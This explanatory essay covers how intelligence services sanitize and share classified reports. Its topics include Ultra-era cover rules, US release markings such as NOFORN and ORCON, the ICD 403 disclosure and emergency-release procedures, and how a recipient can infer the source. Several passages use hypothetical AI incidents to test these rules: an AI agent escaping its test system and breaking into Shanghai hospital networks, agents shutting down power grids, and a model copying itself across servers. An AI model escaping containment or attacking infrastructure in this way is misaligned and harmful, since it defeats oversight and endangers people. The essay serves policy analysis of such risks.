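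The rules first limited who could know about Ultra, which normally went no lower than the headquarters of an army or its air force equivalent. There it went to the commander, the chief of staff, the senior intelligence and operations officers and a few others. Holding one of these posts was not enough to entitle an officer to see it. Each recipient was briefed and signed a form, and specially assigned officers deciphered the messages and delivered them by hand. In smaller headquarters they also collected and destroyed the copies. The War Department did not want anyone who had left such a post to go where the enemy might capture him.

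Commanders also had to disguise how they used the information. The War Department ruled that "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source. A commander had to arrange a reconnaissance flight or other suitable camouflage before attacking a specific ship or land target known from Ultra. Sailors in a convoy who saw a scout plane before the bombers came could assume it had found them. The flight also gave the commander a real sighting that he could share with people who knew nothing of Ultra. But a scout that flew straight to every convoy would have aroused suspicion, so a careful commander also had reason to send some flights over empty sea.

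Briefers could tell pilots only what aerial reconnaissance or other ordinary means might have revealed, and only if the mission depended on it. They were to attribute it to another source whenever they could. Written orders to units outside the circle could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship known only from Ultra. Under these rules, an order to intercept the *Corvina* could not have mentioned her name or the time, 02:00.

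The restrictions on using Ultra eased once other sources had reported the same thing, although officers still could not reveal its role. A commander with no second source and no flying weather might have had to let a convoy pass. The regulations show what the War Department required, but not how often commanders obeyed or how many targets they let go.

### The Coventry legend

According to a popular story, Winston Churchill knew in advance that German bombers would attack Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, and let it happen to protect Ultra. *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry* traces the claim to F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*, written from memory and published in 1974. Winterbotham recalled that a decrypt had named the city at three o'clock that afternoon and that he had telephoned the news to Downing Street. According to Strange History (2015), Anthony Cave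 Brown presented the story as fact in a 1975 book, and N. E. Evans argued against it in detail in a military journal in 1976.

An Air Ministry note, which survives in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"*, gives a different account. On 11 November officials learned that a German prisoner had told his room-mate of a huge raid on Coventry and Birmingham between the 15th and the 20th. The same day, "another source" reported plans for a gigantic raid code-named Moonlight Sonata. By the next day, air intelligence expected a heavy attack at the full moon but had three possible target areas. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), the code name came from Enigma decrypts, which did not reveal the target. The Air Ministry had left out that attribution, as the drafter did for the *Corvina*.

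On the afternoon of the raid, a member of Churchill's private office wrote in his diary that "its exact destination the Air Ministry find it difficult to determine." In his account, published by the International Churchill Society (2009), he adds that nobody knew the target until the Germans turned their navigation beam on the city. He wrote the diary entry that day, whereas Winterbotham was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier.

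The government also acted on the intelligence it had. At three in the morning on 14 November, the Air Staff issued orders to jam the German beams, attack the bombers' airfields and concentrate night fighters and anti-aircraft guns against the raid. According to Ghost Bombers, Coventry's own defences were strengthened as well. The only recorded warning that named the city came from the prisoner, so nobody had reason to suppress it to protect Ultra. The Week's *History detective* reports that people at the top of the intelligence establishment still tell the story that Coventry was sacrificed to protect Ultra, but it is poor evidence of the harm that protecting a source has done.

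### Real and invented second sources

A cover source can be real, such as the copy from Mexico City or the scout plane over the convoy. The service had first learned the facts another way, but each cover source could withstand inspection. Lansing could let sceptics see a coded telegram from the Washington office, and the plane's crew could describe what they had seen.

Using a real source as cover puts that source at risk. If the British account had leaked, the telegraph employee in Mexico City would have been in danger, and Britain was prepared to lose the older code. In the shipping case, the smugglers may learn that customs has a file on them. A service should choose a cover source it can do without and make sure that anyone involved can survive exposure.

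A service that invents a source has to keep making things up. If the port police ask to meet the informant or put another question to him, the service needs a further lie that fits the first. The lie may also mislead the service's friends. An analyst who receives the original report and later a version credited to a fictitious informant may count them as two independent reports and become more confident than the single phone call justifies. An invented source is also hard to reconcile with the consistency rule for tearlines, and a recipient who discovers the deception has reason to doubt the threat as well as the informant.

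The people who suffer most may have had nothing to do with the leak. Lansing's remark about endangered lives led the German investigators to suspect their own embassy staff. The staff's superiors vouched for them, but a harsher government might have punished them without checking. If the service told the port police that a dockworker had reported the *Corvina*, and the smugglers found out, they would start looking for a dockworker.

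## What do markings such as NOFORN and REL TO permit?

After a drafter cuts or rewords a report, someone must still state who may read it. American intelligence agencies do this with a line of capital letters, called the banner, at the top and bottom of each page, and a short code before each paragraph. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 710 governs these markings. Under its first version, the Intelligence Community's *Classification and Control Markings System* (2009), officers had to use the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive controls. A new version replaced it in 2013, but the same instruction appears in the handbook of permitted markings, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016). ODNI reviews the handbook at least once a year, so some details may have changed since that edition.

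Suppose an American agency intercepted the call about the *Corvina*, and a page of its report reads:

> TOP SECRET//SI//ORCON/NOFORN
>
> (TS//SI//OC/NF) In a call intercepted on 8 October, a shipping agent told the captain about the plan.
>
> (S//REL TO USA, GBR, NLD) The *Corvina* is likely to be carrying weapons when she docks this week.
>
> (S//REL TO USA, GBR) She will unload at berth 14.

The classification comes first. A double slash separates one category of marking from the next, and a single slash separates entries within a category. SI stands for "special intelligence", a compartment for intercepted communications. ORCON and NOFORN, which are shortened to OC and NF in the paragraph codes, limit who may receive the text. British officials may receive the second and third paragraphs, but Dutch officials may receive only the second.

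The banner combines the highest classification on the page with the most restrictive release marking, so the sentence about the phone call makes the banner NOFORN. If the drafter deletes that sentence, the banner becomes SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR, because Britain is the only foreign country on the release lists of both remaining paragraphs. If one of those paragraphs were releasable only to Britain and the other only to the Netherlands, the banner would again be NOFORN, even though each country could receive one paragraph. An officer who looks only at the banner may therefore withhold paragraphs that the originator has already cleared for release.

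A report may not be releasable even if every paragraph in it is. ODNI warns that facts may need a higher classification or tighter controls when they appear together, if the combination reveals a connection that none of them reveals alone.

### What each marking allows

The Intelligence Community's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, a companion to ICD 710, defines the four release markings. ORCON is a separate control that officers can combine with some of them.

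| Marking | What a holder may do | Who can widen access |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | Share it with cleared Americans, but no foreign government or national | The originator |
| REL TO [list] | Give a copy to the listed countries or organisations | The originator |
| DISPLAY ONLY [list] | Show or read it to those listed, without leaving a copy | The originator |
| RELIDO | Ask a senior disclosure official whether a foreign government may have it | That official |
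| ORCON | Pass it only to recipients the originator has approved | The originator |

Originators use these markings to record their decisions about release. NOFORN is the most restrictive of the four, but the originator can still consent to release. RELIDO (releasable by information disclosure official) leaves the decision to a disclosure official, who may be easier to reach than the officer who wrote the report. An originator can also combine RELIDO with REL TO to approve release to some countries immediately and let the disclosure official add others without asking again.

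ORCON restricts sharing between American agencies as well as sharing abroad. A variant, ORCON-USGOV, gives advance approval to share a report with all executive departments, and to share finished analysis with the intelligence committees of Congress. When ORCON appears with REL TO, the listed countries receive the report in its first distribution, but nobody may send it further without the originator's permission. Officers may not combine ORCON with RELIDO, because ORCON reserves release decisions for the originator, while RELIDO lets another official make them.

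An officer who reuses classified text that has no release marking must treat it as NOFORN if it dates from before 28 June 2010. Newer text counts as RELIDO unless it carries another distribution control, such as ORCON, in which case it also counts as NOFORN.

A disclosure officer can re-mark a document for a new foreign recipient after the originator has cleared it. The officer must do so before the document leaves the US government, and must keep a version with the original markings. The Intelligence Community says this is to protect American intelligence relationships. For example, an old banner could show Dutch officials that Washington had shared more with London than with them, and the letters SI would reveal that the information came from an intercept. Any authorised holder can challenge a marking they think is wrong, and can separately appeal a refusal to release.

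### The third-party rule and action-on conditions

Under the third-party rule, a service that receives intelligence from a foreign partner may not pass it to anyone else without the partner's consent. ODNI tells American officers applying the rule to their own reports to write REL TO and name the countries if the partner allows wider sharing. If the partner forbids this, or if they have no decision from the partner or the originating agency, they write NOFORN.

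The rule can bar a foreign service from seeing information it supplied. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions a foreign official whose service gave information to the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and later saw it labelled NOFORN. The official did not explain how this happened, but an American analyst who followed ODNI's default for unmarked foreign material would have applied that label.

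Action-on conditions limit what a recipient may do with intelligence. A recipient who wants to arrest someone, launch a strike, start a prosecution or send a diplomatic protest based on a report must first ask the service that supplied it. The supplier considers what the target would conclude from the action and whether the action could be explained another way. The Ultra regulations similarly required a commander to arrange a reconnaissance flight before attacking a convoy. In the *Corvina* case, the Americans might give the berth number to British customs officers on condition that the officers board several ships that night.

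These conditions cause delays. The lorries may leave while a port official who knows about the rifles waits for an answer from Washington. A service that sends an urgent warning should therefore settle in advance which protective steps the recipient may take without asking.

Suppliers sometimes object to the action their intelligence would support, whether or not it would expose a source. Late in 2025, Britain and Canada reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because they believed American strikes on the boats broke international law, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (September 2026). Contributors to Just Security warned that continuing to supply information that helped the strikes could itself be unlawful. The two governments appear to have kept sharing intelligence on other subjects.

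### Markings in other countries

Other governments use labels similar to NOFORN. The nearest British equivalent is UK EYES ONLY. Australia uses AUSTEO, short for Australian Eyes Only, and Canada uses Canadian Eyes Only. ODNI keeps a comparison of Five Eyes markings so that American officers can translate them. When an American document includes a paragraph from a British Secret document, that paragraph is marked (//GBR S).

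NATO has its own classification levels, which run from NATO RESTRICTED to COSMIC TOP SECRET. An American officer who quotes NATO material must note that the document's American declassification date does not apply to those paragraphs, because the United States cannot declassify NATO material on its own timetable.

Chinese and Russian law each define three levels of state secret. Much less is public about how the two countries' intelligence services label reports for foreign readers, whether they use anything like REL TO or ORCON, and how they treat a partner's restrictions. An American official who sent Beijing a warning could not predict from published rules which Chinese agencies would read it. Both countries do share intelligence. The Atlantic Council mentions reports that Russia has given Iran targeting intelligence on American facilities, and says that China has received Russian military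 intelligence and training in exchange for technology with military uses.

### Who has to obey a marking?

An American officer who ignores a marking can face punishment and, in rare cases, prosecution. An ally that ignores one risks receiving less intelligence in future, but this threat has limited force. In 2017, sensitive British intelligence leaked to the American press and President Trump disclosed Israeli information related to Syria. Both partners were angry, but Byman found that cooperation resumed after almost all such episodes. A recipient may also be unable to keep its promise to protect the information, because courts occasionally reveal foreign intelligence that a defendant needs for a fair trial.

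A rival has no intelligence-sharing relationship to lose by ignoring a marking. An American agency could decide to release an AI incident warning to China and mark it REL TO USA, CHN. The label would permit American officials to hand over the text, but in Beijing it would only be a request. The Chinese government could pass the warning to its own intelligence services or to Moscow. Marking it DISPLAY ONLY would let Chinese officials see the warning without keeping a copy, but they could memorise a short warning or write it down after the meeting. Since no marking can protect the text once a rival has seen it, the sender has to remove anything it is unwilling to let the rival use.

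### How NOFORN became a default

Byman interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and other experts from the United States and allied countries, all anonymously. He concluded that American agencies often default to NOFORN even when a report contains nothing about highly sensitive sources or methods. One allied official told him, "It's NOFORN, and it has always been that way."

*Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) had made the same argument. Sean Corbett is a retired British intelligence officer who spent two years inside the American system trying to improve sharing, and James Danoy was the US national intelligence manager for Europe. They put much of the blame on the rules. The directives encourage release but attach conditions to it, each agency interprets the directives differently, and the Defense Department has further rules for military information. Only a policy expert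 could reconcile them, so a busy analyst chooses the label that cannot cause trouble.

Asking for permission also takes effort. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who wanted to discuss a CIA or NSA report with a Five Eyes colleague had to ask the originating agency whether it had already shared the report. Confirmation often took weeks even when it had, partly because each report received a new tracking number at every stage. RELIDO could have shortened the process, but as of 2022 the Defense Department, which contains nine of the eighteen American intelligence agencies, had not adopted it. Analysts there often handled disclosure as an extra duty, with minimal training.

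Personal incentives also discourage sharing. Byman found that the imbalance the 9/11 Commission described in 2004 persists, with significant punishments for improper sharing and few rewards for sharing well. Some reforms that followed the commission's report made foreign sharing harder. Officials set up more centres where several agencies worked together. Previously, one agency could let a cleared foreign colleague read a report, but now all of them had a say, and the strictest usually prevailed.

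The two studies are less independent than they look. Byman cites Corbett and Danoy on the NOFORN default, and both studies quote the same remark, that the United States has information security policies and only "exceptions" for sharing. Byman acknowledges that his questions often concentrated on problems, and that the vast majority of his interviewees stressed the value of what they received. Neither study estimates how many NOFORN reports an agency could safely have released, although agencies have to report every year on how they use release markings. The interviews are good evidence that officials default to NOFORN and that allies resent it, but they cannot show how often officials do so.

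Corbett and Danoy propose reversing the default, so that reports would be releasable to the Five Eyes unless the drafter justified a tighter marking. They would also give Five Eyes staff who work inside American agencies the same access as dual citizens. Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation already makes its finished reports releasable to the Five Eyes by default, and a tighter marking needs a strong justification and very senior approval. The change is probably easier for Australia, which receives most of its shared intelligence from the United States. An agency that runs its own agents and satellites has more to lose from a careless release.

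### The case for caution

Byman, who wants more sharing, thinks the danger to sources and to collection systems worth billions of dollars has grown. Al-Qaeda had little chance of placing a spy inside a Western service, but China and Russia have capable services that are trying hard to do so and have had successes. Russia has repeatedly penetrated Poland's security establishment since the Cold War, and other NATO members hesitate to share with Hungary and Turkey because of those two countries' dealings with Moscow. All five members of the Five Eyes have also had serious lapses.

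The risk rises with the number of recipients. When several countries exchange intelligence as a group, members tend to send only what they would trust the least secure member to protect. A report marked REL TO fourteen countries may therefore be very general.

Marking reports NOFORN by default protects ordinary material along with sensitive material, which makes the label a poorer guide to what is sensitive. One former senior American official told Byman that the country "no longer knows what its intelligence crown jewels are." Byman judges that withholding intelligence probably does more harm than leaks do, though he admits that nobody can measure what allies would have done with reports they never saw. His argument is strongest for subjects where exposure would do little damage, such as climate security, and he suggests that agencies practise sharing on those subjects first.

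### American sharing in 2025 and 2026

A REL TO marking permits an agency to share a report but does not oblige anyone to send it. Much of the recent disruption in American sharing has come from political decisions about what to send. In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and then resumed it. *'Everybody loves a winner'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the flow had returned to full strength by August 2026, as Ukrainian strikes damaged Russia's oil industry. The flow may have weakened since. Svendsen's *On @Intstrategist's Radar* (2026), a list of news stories from October, includes a New York Times headline in which Ukraine says it received no intelligence about strikes on two nights in a row.

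Closer allies have also complained. In 2025 critics alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had ordered agencies to withhold details of the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations. The Atlantic Council describes the resulting unease within the Five Eyes. Such an order would have worked like a NOFORN marking on a whole subject. The United States and Israel also allegedly failed to notify Gulf partners in the opening days of the war with Iran. Some Australian experts want a classified audit of how far their country depends on American intelligence. Sweden is creating a civilian foreign intelligence agency and Japan a central intelligence body, although both have reasons of their own.

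Sharing inside the US government has also suffered. Banco and Landay report that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of all eighteen agencies. They also report that none of the council's assessments has focused on the Iran war. The CIA says it participates fully, and an ODNI official says output is close to its historical level. Late in 2025, the FBI withheld some intelligence for several weeks from the National Counterterrorism Center, which convenes agencies over sensitive terrorism tearlines. The FBI's leaders thought the center had overstepped its authority by looking into the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

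Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress, first after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025 and again after the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has resumed the briefings to Congress on election threats that stopped in 2025.

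## Who decides to tell a foreign government, and how fast?

If a report already carries a REL TO marking for the country in danger, officials can hand it over at once. If it doesn't, someone has to ask for permission first. ODNI set out the procedure in a March 2013 directive, *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (ICD 403), and by October 2014 it had added four policy guidance documents, 403.1 to 403.4. When ODNI published these documents, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the earlier rules had, as far as anyone knew, never been public.

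Some of the offices in these texts may have changed since. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that ODNI had put a senior official on leave as part of a wider effort to shrink the office. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reported that by October Jay Clayton had introduced sweeping changes to undo the work of his last two predecessors.

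### From the originator to the Director

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that an AI agent at a company in Shanghai has escaped from its test system and is getting into the city's hospital networks. A State Department official reads the report, which is marked NOFORN, and wants to warn Beijing.

The official has to ask the NSA, which originated the intelligence. The request can be approved there by a foreign disclosure and release officer, the senior official who runs the agency's disclosure programme, or the head of the agency. ODNI lets only government officials make these decisions, so a contractor could not approve the warning. The disclosure officer consults the agency's lawyers if the release might break American or international law. The NSA must also consult any other agency whose operations the release could put at risk.

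The NSA generally has seven working days to answer the official's request. An agency that needs longer must explain the delay and say when it expects to finish. ODNI accepts that exceptional cases may need a faster answer but sets no deadline for them. It does give agencies a 24-hour deadline for urgent tearline requests.

If the NSA refuses, it must give its reasons in writing. The State Department official can then propose different wording, which the NSA must try to accommodate. An unresolved dispute goes to the heads of the two organisations and then to the Director of National Intelligence, whose decision is final. ODNI sets no time limit for these steps either. Even seven working days may be optimistic, given the weeks-long delays Corbett and Danoy described.

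The recipient's job also affects the procedure. ODNI's *Procedures for Interagency Coordination Prior to Foreign Disclosure and Release* (guidance 403.4) covers ministers, ambassadors and other senior foreign officials, who might take an intelligence judgment as a statement of American foreign policy. Before briefing them, an agency must consult ODNI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Pentagon's intelligence chief, who have up to seven business days to reply. In its proposal, the agency must identify the sourcing and say whether the official will keep a copy. If the approved analysis contains differing views, the briefer must normally include them, without saying which agency holds which.

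These extra consultations are not required for warnings to senior foreign intelligence officials. The NSA would therefore need fewer consultations to warn a Chinese intelligence service than to warn the Chinese foreign ministry, although the intelligence service is the reader most likely to study the warning for clues about its source.

ICD 403 does not cover warnings to private organisations abroad unless the Director of National Intelligence designates them as foreign entities. ODNI otherwise limits that term to governments, international organisations of states and coalitions. Without a designation, the NSA could not use this procedure to warn the company in Shanghai or the hospitals, and would have to rely on the Chinese government to tell them.

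### Faster and slower routes

A routine request to the originator is one of several ways to get a warning out. ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release Requiring Interagency Coordination* (guidance 403.2) describes most of the others.

| Situation | Who approves | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Standing guidance covers the country and topic | The agency's disclosure officer | Usually no further consultation |
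| An agency wants to widen its standing guidance slightly | The head of that agency | Five business days' notice to other agencies |
| The country or topic is new | The Director of National Intelligence | No fixed limit |
| A particular event calls for special instructions | The Director of National Intelligence | No fixed limit, but he can skip some consultation |
| No standing guidance applies | The originator | Generally seven working days |
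| An emergency leaves no time for the usual procedure | The head of an intelligence agency, or a designated official | None, but a report must follow |

Standing guidance is often part of a memorandum of understanding that lists the topics and classification levels an agency may share. The guidance is slow to set up because, for a new country or topic, the agency must describe the expected benefit, risks and likely recipients, coordinate with the CIA, and get a foreign policy review from the State Department. Once the guidance exists, officials can usually act on it without repeating those steps.

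It would therefore help to decide, before an AI incident happens, what agencies may tell China about it. The new US-China channel gives American officials someone to call, but it does not by itself authorise them to pass on classified intelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentions a dialogue on AI scheduled for November and says the one-page Chinese statement on the summit gave few details.

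When there is no standing guidance and no emergency, the quickest route is probably a special instruction from the Director. He can issue one for a particular event when the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security and foreign policy, directs him to or other policymakers ask. He would normally consult a committee of the agencies first, but can skip this if the event requires speed. Releases under the instruction must still meet the usual criteria.

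### Information under other rules

ICD 403 covers only national intelligence. A separate policy, National Disclosure Policy 1, governs classified military information. If American forces found a dangerous fault in an AI system they use to select targets, they would probably have to follow that policy to tell another country about it.

Nuclear weapons data has stricter protection. The Atomic Energy Act allows officials to give Restricted Data, such as weapon designs, to a foreign government only under an agreement for cooperation. The same rule covers Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name and mostly concerns how the armed forces store and use nuclear weapons. If an agency discovered that an AI model could design a warhead, it might be able to warn another government, but it would need such an agreement to show the design as proof.

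Agencies also may not release information from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) unless the act or the court that supervises the surveillance permits it. The emergency guidance contains the same exclusion, so an agency could not avoid it by declaring an emergency.

Other classified information falls under a more permissive rule, *Foreign disclosure of classified information* in the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency may pass another agency's classified information to a foreign government in accordance with the law or at the president's direction, unless the originator has marked it as needing prior authorisation. A classified test result from a civilian department might come under this regulation instead of ICD 403. Officials would first have to work out whether a test of an AI model counts as intelligence.

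### Could a rival pass the tests?

ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (guidance 403.1) requires every release to fit American policy and bring an identifiable benefit to the United States. For example, a release might support White House policy, bring comparable information in return, support an agreement with another country, or help American intelligence work. Saving foreign lives is not among these examples, although agencies have a separate duty to warn the intended victims of some violent attacks. A warning to Beijing could still meet these requirements, because it would support the September 2026 agreement and because an agent loose in Shanghai's hospitals might reach American ones.

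The agency must also be confident that the foreign government will not pass the intelligence to anyone else without the originator's approval, is able and intends to guard it about as well as the United States does, and will not use it for another purpose or in a way that harms American interests. To judge this, officials can draw on counterintelligence assessments or ask the State Department or the embassy.

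Chinese officials can keep a secret, but they have little reason to keep one for Washington. They might also misuse what they are told, which is a particular worry with AI incidents. An explanation of how the agent broke into hospitals in Shanghai could also help a Chinese intelligence officer break into American hospitals.

China may pass on intelligence that the United States shares with it. According to The Japan Times (2022), American officials met senior Chinese officials about half a dozen times in the three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They presented intelligence on the Russian troop build-up and asked China to urge Moscow not to invade. After one exchange in December, they obtained intelligence that Beijing had passed the information to Moscow and told the Russians that Washington was trying to sow discord.

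The South China Morning Post's *US sought China's help to avoid Ukraine invasion* quotes a person familiar with the matter who gave the same account. Both articles rely on unnamed people describing what American intelligence had found, so the second only weakly confirms the first. If the account is right, China failed the test on passing intelligence to others by giving it to Russia, the country it was about. American officials kept talking to the Chinese anyway, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser mentions a meeting with the Chinese ambassador hours before the invasion.

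In exceptional cases, ICD 403 allows agencies to share intelligence with a government that is unlikely to protect it, provided that the expected benefits outweigh the damage from any likely compromise. Sharing with a rival would usually require this exception. Sanitizing the intelligence makes the exception easier to meet by limiting the damage. An American official preparing a warning for Beijing should assume that Moscow will read it too and ask whether it would still be worth sending.

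Some releases are prohibited however large the benefit. The third-party rule still applies, so agencies could not pass on a British report about the Shanghai agent until Britain agreed. Agencies also may not release non-public intelligence about a US person unless the rules on collecting and sharing such information allow it. Those rules generally treat a company incorporated in the United States as a US person. If the dangerous model came from an American developer, the drafter might therefore have to leave out the developer's name, even though the Chinese would need to know which model to switch off.

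### Intelligence about the recipient

Agencies generally need the approval of the Director of National Intelligence to give a country intelligence about itself or its territories. The Director must consider the originator's views and can refer the question to the NSC. ODNI gives no reason for the rule, but a government warned about a threat on its own territory is also the one that could learn the most from how the threat was detected.

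The 2021 troop intelligence concerned Russia, so the rule did not prevent showing it to China. The rule would apply to the intercept about the company in Shanghai. Removing every mention of the intercept would not change that, because the report would still be about something happening in China.

One exception to the rule covers intelligence that the United States produced jointly with the recipient country or obtained with its help, consent or request. If Chinese officials noticed the trouble in the hospitals and asked Washington to investigate, U.S. agencies could share their findings with them. A general promise to exchange warnings is less likely to qualify, because the exception depends on how an agency obtained the intelligence, and China would not have asked the United States to intercept Chinese companies' messages.

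The other exception is for "a clear and overriding benefit" to the United States. The wording leaves some doubt about who decides whether a benefit qualifies. Read literally, it exempts any release with such a benefit from the rule, so an agency head could approve one alone. But the same guidance reserves difficult releases for the Director, so a cautious official would ask him first. A danger about to spread to American hospitals would probably meet the standard, while one confined to Chinese hospitals might not.

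The Director must also approve any release that would identify a source, reveal a particular collection operation even by inference, or endanger a collection system. Editing can often keep a warning from doing any of these things, but it is harder to avoid revealing an operation by inference when only a few people could have known about the incident.

### Emergency release

ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* (guidance 403.3) allows the head of an intelligence agency, or their designee, to skip the usual procedure when it is too slow and there is an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland. The agency can then give the intelligence to a government that could not normally receive it, despite markings such as NOFORN or ORCON. It should try to consult the originator, ODNI, the CIA and the State Department first, but it does not have to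 wait for them if there is no time.

ODNI describes an emergency as a situation that officials expect within the next 24 hours and that could do one of four kinds of harm:

- endanger American, allied, coalition or friendly military forces;
- endanger American, allied or coalition civilians;
- damage or destroy critical infrastructure or other facilities in the United States or a friendly country;
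- cause the failure of a joint diplomatic, military or intelligence operation vital to American interests.

The agency must share only the minimum, and only with people who need it to deal with the threat. It must sanitize the text as far as practical and use the tearline if the report has one. If the drafter wrote a good tearline, most of the sanitizing is already done. The agency sends the warning through government channels and asks the recipient to promise to protect it, in a signed agreement where practical.

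The agency has to report the release to the originator within 24 hours, or as soon as the emergency permits, and in any case within 30 days. It must describe what it shared, with whom and how, and justify treating the situation as an imminent threat. ODNI also receives a report. The originator loses its veto over the release, but the report lets it start protecting a source who may now be in danger.

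The intelligence keeps its classification and markings even after a foreign government has read it. Chinese diplomats could therefore know about the agent while American hospital managers are still not allowed to. Permission to share also ends with the emergency. If Chinese engineers had more questions two weeks later, the Americans would need a new authorisation to answer them from classified reports.

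The emergency guidance probably overrides the rule on intelligence about the recipient, because ODNI calls emergency release an exception to the processes in ICD 403 and guidance 403.1. If so, the NSA's director could warn Beijing about the agent in Shanghai without waiting for the Director of National Intelligence. It is less clear whether an emergency also overrides the need for a foreign partner's consent. The exception is to "processes", which may not include an outright ban on release without consent, and an agency that guessed wrong could lose the partner's cooperation.

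### Which AI incidents count as emergencies?

ODNI wrote the guidance in 2014 with attacks and military operations in mind, and it does not mention AI. Only some incidents would fit it easily.

| What American intelligence learns | Could an agency use emergency release to warn China? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent on servers in China will probably shut down an American power grid tonight. | Yes. The danger is to American infrastructure, and China can switch off the servers. |
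| The agent will probably shut down a Chinese power grid tonight. | Perhaps. People could die, but they are not American or allied civilians. |
| AI trading agents will probably force a Chinese stock exchange to close tomorrow. | Probably not. The likely harm is financial, and China may not count as friendly. |
| A model has copied itself to servers in several countries, and nobody knows what it will do. | Probably not, unless there is evidence that it will do serious harm within a day. |
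| A Chinese company will release a model next month that can help users make a dangerous virus. | No. The harm is too far off. |

The text is most helpful when the United States would be a victim, even if the recipient is a rival. When only Chinese people are in danger, an official would have to rely on the general phrase "imminent threat to life", which does not mention nationality. ODNI says an emergency "may include" the four kinds of harm, so they seem to be examples rather than a complete list. An official who wanted a stronger justification could point to any Americans in the affected hospitals, since a threat to their lives is on the list.

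Slow-moving dangers are the hardest to fit under the emergency standard. Suppose a hidden flaw in a widely used model has a 2 percent chance each day of causing a fatal accident at a Chinese chemical plant. The chance of an accident within 60 days is about 70 percent, but on any given day an official would not expect one in the next 24 hours. The case for a warning is strong from the start, yet the danger might never meet the standard.

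A danger three days away raises a similar problem. It is too distant for emergency release, but an originator that takes seven working days to answer would reply too late. Waiting until one day remained would leave the recipient less time to find the faulty system and shut it down. A special instruction from the Director would suit both cases better, because it has no 24-hour limit and he can also approve the release of intelligence about the recipient.

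Clayton would issue the warning, and President Trump has also put him in charge of a White House group that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). This could save time, since he would already know whom to call at an American developer. But the group is also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, so Clayton might be slower to tell Beijing about a failure in an American model than about one in a Chinese model.

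## Can the recipient work back to the source?

American agencies need special approval to release anything that would reveal a collection operation by inference. Someone therefore has to predict what a reader could infer, usually a drafter who already knows where the information came from. A berth number can look harmless to an officer who has read the whole intercepted call, but the smuggler who made the call will remember saying it.

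### Clues in a clean text

A detail that few people knew is the clearest clue, and the target can often count those people from its own visitor books, mailing lists and phone records. A wrong detail can be even more revealing. Suppose the shipping agent told the captain of the *Corvina* to use berth 14, and the port moved the ship to berth 16 an hour later. Everyone else in the gang heard only about berth 16. If the police turn up at berth 14, the smugglers know that the information came from the agent's conversation with the captain.

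Timing can also help a recipient narrow the search for the source. Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1999), a formerly Top Secret history of the NSA that the US National Archives has released in part, describes a case from 1986. Libyan and East German officials met on 26 March, and the next day the State Department told the East German envoy in Washington to restrain Libyan terrorists who were plotting an attack in West Berlin. The timing convinced the East Germans that the United States had an agent in the planning group. American officials later said that there was no agent and that all their evidence came from technical intelligence.

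A target can also learn from a warning's stated confidence, which the drafter of a tearline is not allowed to change. A firm warning about a plan that only two people discussed suggests that somebody heard them. If a service says on Monday that an attack is possible and on Wednesday that it is very likely, the plotters will review what they said in between.

A reader with two versions of a text can compare them, as German investigators did with the date on the Zimmermann telegram. In the National Archives release of Johnson's book, censors blacked out the name of a foreign service whose relations with the NSA suffered after 1983. The Intercept's *The KAL 007 Shootdown* (2017) reproduces an in-house NSA article that borrows the same passage and leaves the name in. A reader who compares the two can identify the service as Japan's signals intelligence organisation.

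### The smuggler's arithmetic

Each clue makes one explanation more or less likely, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change. Suppose the smuggler starts with a 5 percent belief that the police are tapping his phone. A bribed policeman then tells him that a warning named the berth and the hour. The smuggler thinks such a warning is 80 percent likely if there is a tap and 2 percent likely if there isn't, because a dockside gossip would rarely know both facts. His new belief is:

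> (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.68

If the warning names only the port and the week, the smuggler still thinks it 80 percent likely if his phone is tapped, but 40 percent likely if it isn't. The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 smugglers in the same position, 50 of whom have tapped phones.

| | Warning names berth and hour | Warning names port and week |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers with tapped phones who hear of such a warning | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
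| Smugglers with safe phones who hear of one anyway | 19 of 950 | 380 of 950 |
| Belief in a tap afterwards | 40 of 59, about 68% | 40 of 420, about 10% |

The tap produces a warning equally often in both columns, so they differ only in how easily the warning could have come from somewhere else. This is why a good cover source works. If the smuggler knows that customs has a file on the *Corvina*, he might think a precise warning 20 percent likely without a tap, and his belief that there is a tap would rise only to about 17 percent.

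The smuggler's initial suspicion matters just as much. If it had been 20 percent, the vague warning alone would have raised it to 33 percent. The drafter has to guess the initial figure, and someone who has just lost two cargoes is probably more suspicious than the drafter thinks.

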